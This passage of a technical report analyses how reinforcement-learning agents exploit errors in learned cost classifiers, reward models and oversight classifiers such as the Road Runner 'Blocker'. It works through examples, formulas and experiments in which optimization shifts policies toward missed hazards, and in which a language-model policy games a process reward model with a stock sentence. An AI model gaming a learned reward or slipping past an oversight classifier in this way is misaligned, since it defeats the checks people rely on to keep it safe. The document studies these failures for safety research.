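Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern on eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant, roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. They trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's fixed bias terms dominate. For a classifier, the constant is the frequency of each label in the training data. A cost classifier that behaved this way after training on data with 5 percent unsafe frames would output a danger probability near 0.05 in unfamiliar states, and with a cut-off of one half it would call all of them safe. Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, as Lipton and colleagues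 did for their fear model, would move the default to about one half. The drift has exceptions, including inputs constructed to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know when designers can rely on it.

The two results are compatible. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) restricts the claim of runaway outputs to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers. It calls the drift to a constant "in some respect the more dangerous", because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single normalization layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded everywhere. This bound does not ensure that the output is correct. In their small experiments, the outputs of networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of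 the data, while those of networks with it levelled off.

Lower confidence helps only if the cost calculation uses it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of a two-class network's last layer with a probability distribution, which keeps confidence far from the data below a limit. They prove that this does not move the boundary where the two classes are equally likely. If the designers set the threshold at a probability of one half, the modified network still misses every hazard the original missed. With a lower threshold, such as 0.1, an unfamiliar state whose danger probability rises from 0.01 to 0.3 would start to incur a cost.

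### What a low error rate fails to guarantee

For one dataset and one policy with a known ratio K, the bound guarantees a low hidden cost if the error rate is low enough. But for any error rate above zero, there can be a dataset and a policy for which the hidden cost reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This happens if the missed hazards lie where the robot can stay and the policy starts there and stays. A guarantee for every policy would therefore require a classifier that misses no hazards in such places.

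Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more informative result for rewards. They assume that a proxy reward has a positive correlation k with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy π₀ visits, and that the new policy π goes nowhere π₀ never goes. They then bound from below how much true reward π gains over π₀. The proof does not depend on what the reward measures, so one can take −c as the true reward and −ĉ as the proxy. The result becomes an upper bound on the rise in true cost:

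(1 − γ)(C(π) − C(π₀)) ≤ (σ/k) [ (1 − γ)(Ĉ(π) − Ĉ(π₀))/σ̂ + √((1 − k²) χ²) ]

Here σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and predicted cost under π₀, and χ² = Σ ρ(s, a)²/ρ₀(s, a) − 1 measures how far the visitation distribution ρ of π is from ρ₀, the visitation distribution of π₀.

Suppose a base policy spends 5 percent of its time in unsafe states, and a classifier recognizes all of them except one region, where the policy spends 0.1 percent of its time. Over the base policy's states, the correlation between predicted and true cost is 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the base policy has a true cost of 5 and a predicted cost of 4.9. A new policy also spends 4.9 percent of its time in recognized unsafe states, but it spends 20 percent in the missed region. Its predicted cost is still 4.9, which meets a limit of 5, but its true cost is 24.9. For this policy χ² is about 40, so by the formula the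 true cost can rise by up to 20.1, and it actually rises by 19.9. If the new policy spent only 0.2 percent of its time in the missed region, χ² would be about 0.001 and the true cost could rise by no more than about 0.1.

When the learned function is a cost, designers also need labels that establish the base policy's true cost, because a safety requirement sets an absolute limit and the theorem only compares a policy with the base policy. The correlation k counts false alarms and missed hazards alike, though only missed hazards hide cost. Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem to justify a penalty on χ² during training. A cost limit does not replace this penalty, because the limit restricts only the total of ĉ, and ĉ is zero throughout the missed region. A penalty on changes in the action probabilities would be easier to compute, but they prove that almost no such penalty can give a similar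 guarantee, because small changes at each step can add up to a large change in where the policy goes.

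## How does optimization steer a policy toward the classifier's mistakes?

Suppose the delivery robot's classifier penalizes one dangerous shortcut and misses another. Training makes the robot take the penalized shortcut less often, and some of those runs shift to the missed shortcut, which earns the same reward at no predicted cost. A simplified version of the training problem can be solved exactly, and the solution gives the number of runs that shift.

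### A formula for the trained policy

Designers often want a trained policy to stay close to the one it started from. They can do this by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let x be a complete run, such as one route across town. Let π₀(x) be the share of runs that take this route before training and π(x) the share afterwards. Then

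KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The divergence is zero if no share has changed. A route that grows from 2 to 20 percent of runs adds 0.2 × log 10, or about 0.46. For a fixed penalty multiplier λ, training then maximizes

Σ π(x) (r(x) − λĉ(x)) − β KL(π, π₀)

where r(x) and ĉ(x) are the reward and predicted cost of the whole run, and β sets the price of departing from the old policy. A small β means strong optimization.

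At the best policy, moving a little probability from one route to another brings no gain. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every route:

r(x) − λĉ(x) − β log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − β = constant

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) exp( (r(x) − λĉ(x)) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Each route's new frequency is its old frequency times a weight that grows exponentially with reward minus penalty.

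*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language models, where x is a response to a prompt and both r and ĉ are learned models. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for a learned safety score, which has a plus sign because training must keep it high. The true cost c appears in neither version. Both papers assume that the policy can set the share of every x freely, so the formula is an idealization for a robot that learns by adjusting a network's weights.

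### Three routes to the same address

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The robot can take a safe detour, a shortcut along the tram tracks that the classifier recognizes as dangerous, or a shortcut past a low chain that the classifier misses. The two shortcuts are equally fast, and each has a true cost of 1.

| Route | Reward | Predicted cost | Before training | β = 0.5, λ = 0 | β = 0.5, λ = 3 | β = 0.25, λ = 3 |
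|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe detour | 1 | 0 | 60% | 17% | 79% | 35% |
| Tram tracks (detected) | 2 | 1 | 38% | 79% | 1% | 0% |
| Low chain (missed) | 2 | 0 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 65% |
| Unsafe runs in total | | | 40% | 83% | 21% | 65% |

Without a penalty, training roughly doubles each shortcut's share. With λ = 3 and β = 0.5, the detour's weight is 0.60 × e² = 4.43, the tram tracks' is 0.38 × e⁻² = 0.05, and the chain's is 0.02 × e⁴ = 1.09. The chain's share is 1.09 out of 5.58, or 20 percent. The robot is safer than it was before training, but nearly all the remaining danger comes from the chain, which the classifier cannot detect.

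Halving β doubles every exponent, so predicted violations nearly vanish while 65 percent of runs go past the chain. With a correct classifier, which would also penalize going past the chain, the same change would cut unsafe runs from about 1 percent to 0.02 percent. Stronger optimization therefore makes the robot safer if the classifier is right about every route, but more dangerous if it fails to flag an unsafe, high-reward route.

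A higher penalty multiplier does not help. The detour and the chain both have a predicted cost of zero, so λ cancels when one divides their shares:

π(chain) / π(detour) = (0.02 / 0.60) × exp( (2 − 1) / β )

At β = 0.5, the chain accounts for at most 19.8 percent of runs, however large λ becomes. If the designers allow a predicted violation in 5 percent of runs, λ stops rising at about 2.1. The tram tracks then account for exactly the allowed 5 percent of runs, and the chain for another 19 percent.

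Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising λ never increases the expected predicted cost. That cost changes at a rate of −Var(ĉ)/β, which is never positive, where Var is the variance across the policy's runs. The same calculation for the true cost gives −Cov(c, ĉ)/β, which is positive when the covariance is negative. If the classifier raises no false alarms, the covariance is at least zero, so a higher λ does not increase true cost. False alarms can make the covariance negative. Suppose the classifier also flags the safe detour by mistake. At β = 0.5, raising λ from 0 to 3 then increases the share of unsafe runs from 83 to 99 percent, because the chain is the only route left without a penalty.

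Many algorithms don't penalize distance from the starting policy and only limit how far each update moves from the previous policy. If each update follows the formula with λ held fixed, the exponential weights multiply, so n updates at β have the same effect as one update at β/n. In the example, at β = 0.5, the chain appears in 65 percent of runs after two updates and 99 percent after four. Limiting the size of each step therefore slows the drift towards the missed hazard but does not cap the total drift.

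### When a missed hazard does not spread

The exact condition for a behaviour to become more common appears in work on a different problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask why language models agree with users' false beliefs more often after training on human feedback. Suppose a behaviour has an initial share p. Let m₁ be the average of exp((r − λĉ)/β) over the starting policy's runs that show the behaviour, and m₀ the average over its other runs. Shapira and colleagues work with a reward alone, but with the penalty included their result reads

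change in share = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

For the chain, this is 0.02 × 0.98 × (54.6 − 4.6) / 5.58, or about 17.6 percentage points, which raises its share from 2 percent to nearly 20 percent.

A hazard that the classifier misses grows only slightly under optimization if it earns no extra reward. If the shortcut past the chain were no faster than the detour, its reward would be 1, and with λ = 3 and β = 0.5 it would end at 3.2 percent of runs. It would still gain some of the runs that leave the tram tracks, but the detour would remain 30 times as common at any strength of optimization.

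Average reward can mislead here. Shapira and colleagues point out that under strong optimization, a few rare responses with very high reward can dominate m₁ and reverse the direction of the change. Suppose the robot can pass the chain in ten ways, all equally common at first, of which nine earn 0.5 and one, a fast way past, earns 4. The average is 0.85, less than the detour earns. Under weak optimization, with β = 10, passing the chain becomes less common relative to the detour. Under stronger optimization, with β = 0.5, the chain's average weight is about 40 times the detour's, and nearly all of it comes from the fast way past.

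The growth is also zero if the policy **cannot reach the hazard**, for example because a locked gate stands in front of the chain. A route with π₀(x) = 0 keeps a share of zero whatever its reward. Chittepu and colleagues restrict their problem to policies that never produce what the starting policy could not. A route that is rare but possible is less protected. If one run in a million passed the chain at first, the chain would catch up with the detour at β of about 0.075. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to try a route before training can reinforce it, so a robot that makes 10,000 runs would probably never discover this one.

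A real policy can also learn routes it never took before. A neural network that learns to drive faster on one street will often drive faster on others, which may lead it onto routes where π₀ was effectively zero. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026), which tested the formula on robot policies, therefore calls it a first-order description of full fine-tuning.

### How this differs from an adversarial example

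A missed hazard that training has made common resembles an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a classifier give the wrong output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, lists a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one potential source of reward gaming, in which an agent exploits an error in its reward function. It distinguishes this from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. A robot that passes the chain does not tamper with anything; the classifier runs as designed but gives the wrong answer.

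An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would move the output, and then change all the pixels at once in the most effective direction. The policy has no access to those weights, and training uses only the classifier's outputs for the states the agent visits. Some algorithms compute a gradient with respect to the action, but through the cost critic, not the classifier. Trial and error can still be enough to find the classifier's mistakes, as it was for an agent in the game Road Runner whose classifier was trained by a human.

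The attacker can also set each pixel separately, while the robot changes its camera frames only by moving through the world. Most pixel patterns that would fool the classifier never reach the robot's camera, so a classifier that fails badly under a gradient attack may still be adequate for a policy that cannot produce those inputs.

In another respect the policy has more freedom than the attacker. Attackers usually keep the alteration small, so that a person would still give the image its original label. The robot's frames need not be close to any labelled frame, so a classifier whose outputs are stable under small changes to its test frames may still be wrong where the robot goes. An attacker also needs only a wrong output, whereas a wrong output affects the robot's behaviour only on a route that earns enough reward to compete with the safe ones.

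### Evidence from learned rewards

The best-known experiments on this kind of optimization use learned rewards, so they are evidence about learned costs only by analogy. In both cases, training favours runs that a frozen model scores too generously. But when a reward model overrates a worthless state, the error itself attracts the agent, whereas a missed hazard only removes a penalty, and the agent goes there for reward that it really earns. The missing penalty is also at most λ per step, while many reward models have no such limit. Exploitation of a cost classifier may therefore be slower or rarer than the reward experiments suggest.

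In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the game score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a network learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score, so the labels contained no human error. The agent and the reward model trained at the same time, with new comparisons added throughout.

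Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In the published curves for these three games, which show one run each, the predicted reward climbs while the true score collapses. The reward models had trained successful agents only while new labels kept correcting them.

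When labelling continues during training, an annotator can mark an exploit as bad as soon as it becomes frequent in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which engineers add the inputs that fooled a classifier to its training data. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, they still saw temporary drops in the true score while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. A robot with a learned cost would be doing real damage during such a drop.

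Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows with the amount of optimization. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of language-model responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized responses against a proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

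The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)
reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. A designer could not tell from the proxy score alone which side of the peak a policy is on. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

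Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more labelled data also reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers tried only these two sizes. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses that move outside the proxy's training distribution, where the link between proxy and gold score weakens. If the proxy differed from the gold score only by well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

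Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. In the three-route example, β likewise determines how far the robot moves towards the chain but does not favour the detour.

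Gao and colleagues also estimate how much fresh labels help. If designers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new proxy for each round, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by b d log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which nobody had tested. In all their experiments the gold standard is itself a model, so the results leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

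### Edits, gradients and training compared

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how well tests that take less compute than training predict its outcome. It applies three forms of pressure to process reward models, which are learned rewards that score each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. The Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the score after the last step is used for the whole solution. The Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is used for the whole solution.

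The mildest form of pressure was editing existing solutions. Rewording a solution without changing its logic shifted the 7-billion-parameter models' scores by an average of 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Some corrupted solutions kept high scores from the Qwen model too.

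For the gradient attack, the researchers used the reward models' weights to search for up to 100 tokens (word fragments) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They then inserted the same tokens into eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. Finally, they trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on the 2024 problems, with the reward model's score as its only reward. This last test requires access only to the reward model's scores, and the policy can write any text.

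| Reward model | Flawed 2025 solutions, score before attack | Score with 100 optimized tokens | Reward after reinforcement learning | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.305 | 0.924 | above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 | no run | no run |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

The small Skywork model failed both tests. The policy trained against it wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so 43 percent of the gain came from style. The other 57 percent remained after the rewording, but the policy solved too few problems for correct answers to explain it.

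The gradient attack made the Qwen model look more robust than it was. The optimized tokens lowered its score on new problems, but under reinforcement learning the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps. The policy had stopped doing mathematics and wrote the same introductory sentence every time, promising to solve the problem step by step. The gradient attack could not have found this exploit because it only inserted tokens into solutions that already contained an error, while the policy could leave out the whole solution, including the error.

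These results come from small samples and a weak policy. The language model solved almost no problems at any stage, so the experiment shows reward rising without any gain in skill, but it could not have shown much loss of skill. The Qwen case is also an imperfect parallel to a missed hazard. An introductory sentence contains no wrong step, so the model's score was arguably correct for the question it was built to answer, though useless as a measure of success. For a cost classifier, the equivalent of the gradient attack is a test that alters recorded frames of known dangers. Such a test covers the tram tracks and ways of disguising them, but it cannot show whether the classifier would miss a chain on a street that nobody has filmed.

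## How did an agent in the game Road Runner fool a classifier trained by a human?

Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on a person's judgments of which actions were unsafe in Atari games, so their experiments are direct evidence about learned costs. In Road Runner, the agent found a way to die that the classifier missed and that earned extra points. The researchers fixed the classifier in about 20 minutes, but it is still unclear why it had failed.

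### From human overseer to Blocker

For about four and a half hours, an untrained agent played a slowed-down game while a researcher watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, then learned to reproduce the researcher's decisions. This classifier, called the Blocker, took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. It blocked and penalized actions as the researcher had, and its weights stayed frozen.

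Nothing in an Atari game is really dangerous, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on Level 1. They chose events that a player can avoid by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognize an imminent catastrophe but did not need to play well.

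The Blocker gave each action a score between 0 and 1 and stopped any action that scored above a cut-off. The researchers started with a very low cut-off and raised it until the agent could learn the game. They checked whether the cut-off let any catastrophes through by testing it on the ones they had already collected, so the test could not cover ways of dying that had not yet come up.

In a later study, a similar check overestimated a Blocker's reliability. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, rebuilt the Blocker for small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. After 1,000 labelled steps, their best Blocker caught every dangerous action in a held-out test set. The agent trained with it still entered the water 22 times, compared with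 100 times for the same agent without a Blocker.

Blocking is stronger than any penalty multiplier, since a flagged action cannot happen at all. To test whether a penalty alone would be enough, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them. In Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best total reward by 15,000 points, so no penalized catastrophe was worth causing. Yet these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent guarded by the Blocker also kept attempting catastrophes, about once every 100,000 frames, and each attempt tested the Blocker again.

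### Why dying paid

In Road Runner, the player is a bird chased along a desert road by a coyote. The bird scores by eating seeds and knocking out the coyote. According to Farama's *Road Runner*, a documentation page for the Atari test environment, the player has three lives and can lose one to the coyote, a truck, a land mine, a cliff or a falling rock. On Level 1, most deaths come from touching the coyote, and the player can prevent them by running away.

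If the agent dies at the right moment, it has to repeat part of Level 1, which benefits an agent that plays Level 1 well and Level 2 badly. Suppose, for illustration, that the repeated stretch is worth 3,000 points and the agent would earn 500 in Level 2 in the same time. Dying then brings 2,500 extra points. A human player would practise Level 2 until they scored more there, but a learning algorithm that reinforces whatever earns most at the moment can stay on Level 1 indefinitely.

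Researchers knew about this trick before the experiment. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Road Runner among the games in which simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximize the score without achieving the game's stated objective. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through this exploit, and that they play very differently from humans. A Blocker that recognized every death on Level 1 would have made the trick impossible. But a Blocker that missed even one kind of death would leave the agent with an unsafe action that earns more reward than the safe alternative, which is when a missed hazard spreads.

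### The failure and the repair

With an early version of the Blocker, the agent seldom died at first. The death rate spiked a few times, which means the Blocker was already missing some deaths. But the agent's reward fell during these spikes, and it did not learn to repeat those deaths.

After 16 million frames, the agent's death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight, and this time the deaths increased its score. Videos of its play showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It kept to the upper edge of the road until it reached the right-hand corner, then stayed there until the coyote caught it. In preliminary runs, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier Blocker.

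The researchers checked the labels on the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the wrong ones, then retrained the network.

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The figure for the early Blocker is an average that presumably includes the long safe period at the start. That would explain why it is less than half the unsupervised rate, even though the agent ended up close to that rate. The repaired Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20 compared with the early one and 50 compared with no oversight. It still let through about 1,000 deaths per 10 million frames, when the goal was zero. The short 2018 conference version by Saunders and colleagues covers only Pong and Space Invaders, where the Blocker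 prevented every catastrophe.

### An unfamiliar position or wrong labels?

Saunders and colleagues presume that the position at the top of the screen fooled the network because it looks different from other positions. They think the agent was in effect searching at random for adversarial examples. Their fix fits this explanation only loosely, because they corrected old labels and mention no new frames from the top of the screen.

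Wrong labels could have caused the failure directly. If a few training frames showed the agent near the top edge with the coyote closing in, and the overseer had failed to block, the Blocker would have learned that dying there was safe. Alternatively, the training data may have contained no such frames, and the corrected labels may have helped indirectly, by teaching the Blocker a cleaner rule about contact with the coyote that also held at the top of the screen. The researchers do not report how many frames showed the top edge or which labels were wrong. They searched for wrong labels partly by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the label, which finds only the mistakes that the Blocker had not learned to repeat.

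Another possible cause is that the Blocker never blocked the action with the lowest danger score. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again after each blocked action, and this rule ensured that it always had a move. In a corner where every move ends in death, the Blocker would therefore allow one fatal move even if the network scored all of them as dangerous. An agent that learned to choose that move first would also avoid the penalty. The repaired Blocker may still have had this flaw without the next agent happening to find it.

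Two simple checks could have narrowed this down. Running both versions of the Blocker on recorded frames from the corner would have shown whether the repair had worked there. Searching the 20,000 training frames for the top edge would have shown whether they included any examples of it.

The evidence that optimization made the gap worse is stronger. The agent's deaths were rare until they began to raise its score, and then they became frequent. Classifiers also miss hazards in unfamiliar situations when no policy trains against them. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids, each with a goal and a cell of lava. They then trained a blocking classifier on the agents' stored experience and used it only in tests on grids the agents had never seen. The classifier reduced the share of runs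 that ended in the lava, but not to zero. No learning took place during those tests, so the misses could not become more common. The Road Runner agent kept learning with its Blocker active for millions of frames, long enough for a rare accident that raised its score to become its normal way of playing.

### Why the Blocker held in Pong

In Pong, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, even with agents other than the one that had supplied its training data. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different architectures and a different learning algorithm, and on a "catastrophe loving" agent they had previously trained on a version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker did not stop agents from mastering the game.

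Unfamiliar states alone did not make this Blocker fail. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans's slides on the experiment, which he helped run, plots the Blocker's output against the paddle's distance from the zone for every frame of one game. Because the human always stepped in early, the training data contained no frame with a distance below 20. The Blocker still blocked every "down" move below 20. It became less certain as the paddle moved lower, further from the training data, but its output never fell below the cut-off. It also needlessly stopped most "up" moves there. In general it was somewhat too cautious, and the blocked agent ended with a slightly lower score than one that was only penalized.

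The hazard in Pong depends on little more than the paddle's height and the direction of its next move. The paddle only moves up and down, so the agent has few ways to make the danger look different. It also has to pass the edge of the dangerous zone, where the human had blocked it many times, before it can reach any depth that the Blocker has not seen. Road Runner has no such boundary, since the coyote can catch the bird at many points on the screen. This difference is probably why about 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for Pong.

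The reward was also smaller: a low paddle can return a few more balls, but that gains far fewer points than a well-timed death does in Road Runner. The "catastrophe loving" agent only partly tests the effect of a stronger incentive, because it received its bonus during earlier training. Once it played behind the Blocker, its attempts presumably brought penalties and no bonus, so it had a habit of entering the forbidden zone but little reason to keep looking for a way in. A harder test would keep giving the bonus for any entry the Blocker missed, over tens of millions of frames.

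### The cost of labelling

If the early Blocker had too few good examples, a longer period of human oversight might have supplied them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the price of this with a short formula. The overseer's time is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations. That number is in turn the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, multiplied by how many observations go by for each one:

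T = t × w × N

Here t is the time per observation, w the number of observations per catastrophe, and N the number of labelled catastrophes. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, w was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The value of w was low because an untrained agent constantly enters the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and w rose to around 100,000.

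| Time per observation | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Overseer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |

The second row is the case the researchers warn about, in which the agent already avoids most catastrophes when oversight begins. They round the time to 110 days of 24 hours each. At eight hours a day, it would take 333 days to teach a network that a paddle should not go too low. The last row uses 0.1 seconds, the fastest they think a human could work.

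The estimate assumes that catastrophes are alike and occur at a steady rate, and Road Runner violates both assumptions. The death in the corner first appeared after 16 million frames. At the Pong overseer's pace, watching that many frames would take 148 days without a break. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to oversee an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from.

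Labelling takes longer when the agent is safer, because the agent causes fewer catastrophes. In Space Invaders, once the overseer had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it had learned that it would not be penalised, and hardly ever went under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to collect examples there. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen. This lowers w only for hazards that are already known. Someone would have had to suspect that the corner in Road Runner was a problem before choosing a starting position to expose it.

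In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that if some situations arise only late in training, either a human has to watch throughout or the system has to detect new situations and call the human back. The detector would then need to be as reliable as the Blocker was supposed to be. Some newer work on robots, such as *UniIntervene++* (2026), does not hand over to a frozen classifier. Its learned intervention agent decides when to take control from the robot's policy and how to correct it, and it keeps learning alongside the policy. A human can still take over from both.

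## What happens when robot arms are trained against learned judgments of their behaviour?

The best-documented experiments with robot arms use learned models of success or reward, so they are evidence about learned costs only by analogy. A failed run that scores well in these experiments corresponds to a hazard that a cost classifier misses. The analogy is imperfect because a missed hazard becomes more common during training only if it also earns real reward.

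### Success classifiers and the failures nobody photographed

For example, a designer might want an arm to push a mug onto a coaster. The designer photographs successes and failures, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and rewards the arm with the logarithm of the classifier's success probability. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe how the policy reaches states unlike any in the photographs, and the classifier wrongly outputs "success" for them. They argue that designers can avoid this only with failure examples that cover the entire state space. A person photographs the failures that come to mind, such as a mug beside the coaster, but training rewards any image the classifier scores highly, perhaps one in which the arm hides the mug from the camera.

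An earlier method, VICE, makes up for missing failure examples by treating every state the policy visits as a failure and retraining the classifier throughout training. A state that exploits the classifier stops scoring well once the policy visits it often. But the classifier learns about success only from the designer's examples, and with camera images VICE usually needed about 50,000 of them.

Singh and colleagues added a step in which the robot, at fixed intervals, shows the user one image and asks whether it is a success. The robot picks the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success among those collected since the last question. The more usual rule, asking about the images where the classifier is least certain, did not work very well in their tests. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so the errors it can exploit are failures that the classifier scores highly.

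They then trained a real arm on three tasks, starting from 80 success images for each, and tested every policy in 10 trials.

| Task | Questions to the user | Training time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
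| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user labelled less than half a percent of the states the arm visited. The fixed classifier's zero success rates are weaker evidence of exploitation than they look, because Singh and colleagues report how often the arm succeeded but not how often the classifier wrongly judged it successful. In their simulated door-opening and ball-pickup tasks, training with a true reward given only on success also failed in most runs. A correct reward can still give a policy too little guidance to learn the task.

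The questioning rule would need to change to find missed hazards. False successes are among the few images that score high, but missed hazards have low danger scores, as do nearly all images from a competent robot. A designer would have to rank the low-scoring images by something else, such as how much reward they earn or how quickly they are becoming more common. The VICE approach has no obvious counterpart for costs, because treating every visited state as unsafe would penalize ordinary safe work.

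### False successes in general-purpose reward models

Newer reward models can score a video of any task against a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) presents two vision-language models trained to do this on a scale from 1 to 5. The larger one was the most accurate overall of 22 models on the paper's own benchmark, which has human-verified labels. The paper reports that more accurate scoring of recorded runs led to better policies, both in simulation and on real robots, and concludes that progress on the benchmark is a meaningful proxy for usefulness. It also warns that small reward errors can affect how much a policy improves.

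In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a competing model trained on more than a million runs from 21 types of robot, including many failures. For each video frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. They also paired videos with instructions for other tasks and set the target progress to zero, so that a correct movement for the wrong task would receive no reward.

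The two models were compared on a real arm that had to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack and put it on the table. Reinforcement learning steered a pretrained policy, and the reward model determined when the task was complete.

| Reward model | Correct success signals | False success signals | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 20% | 55% |
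| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 20% | 85% |

RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm moved an object other than the bowl. The policy improved even though nearly nine in ten of the success signals it received were false. In a longer task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid. The pretrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as complete, so the run moved on to the lid. After training on RoboReward, the arm often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20 percent. After training on Robometer, the success rate rose to 70 percent. Each success rate comes from 20 test trials.

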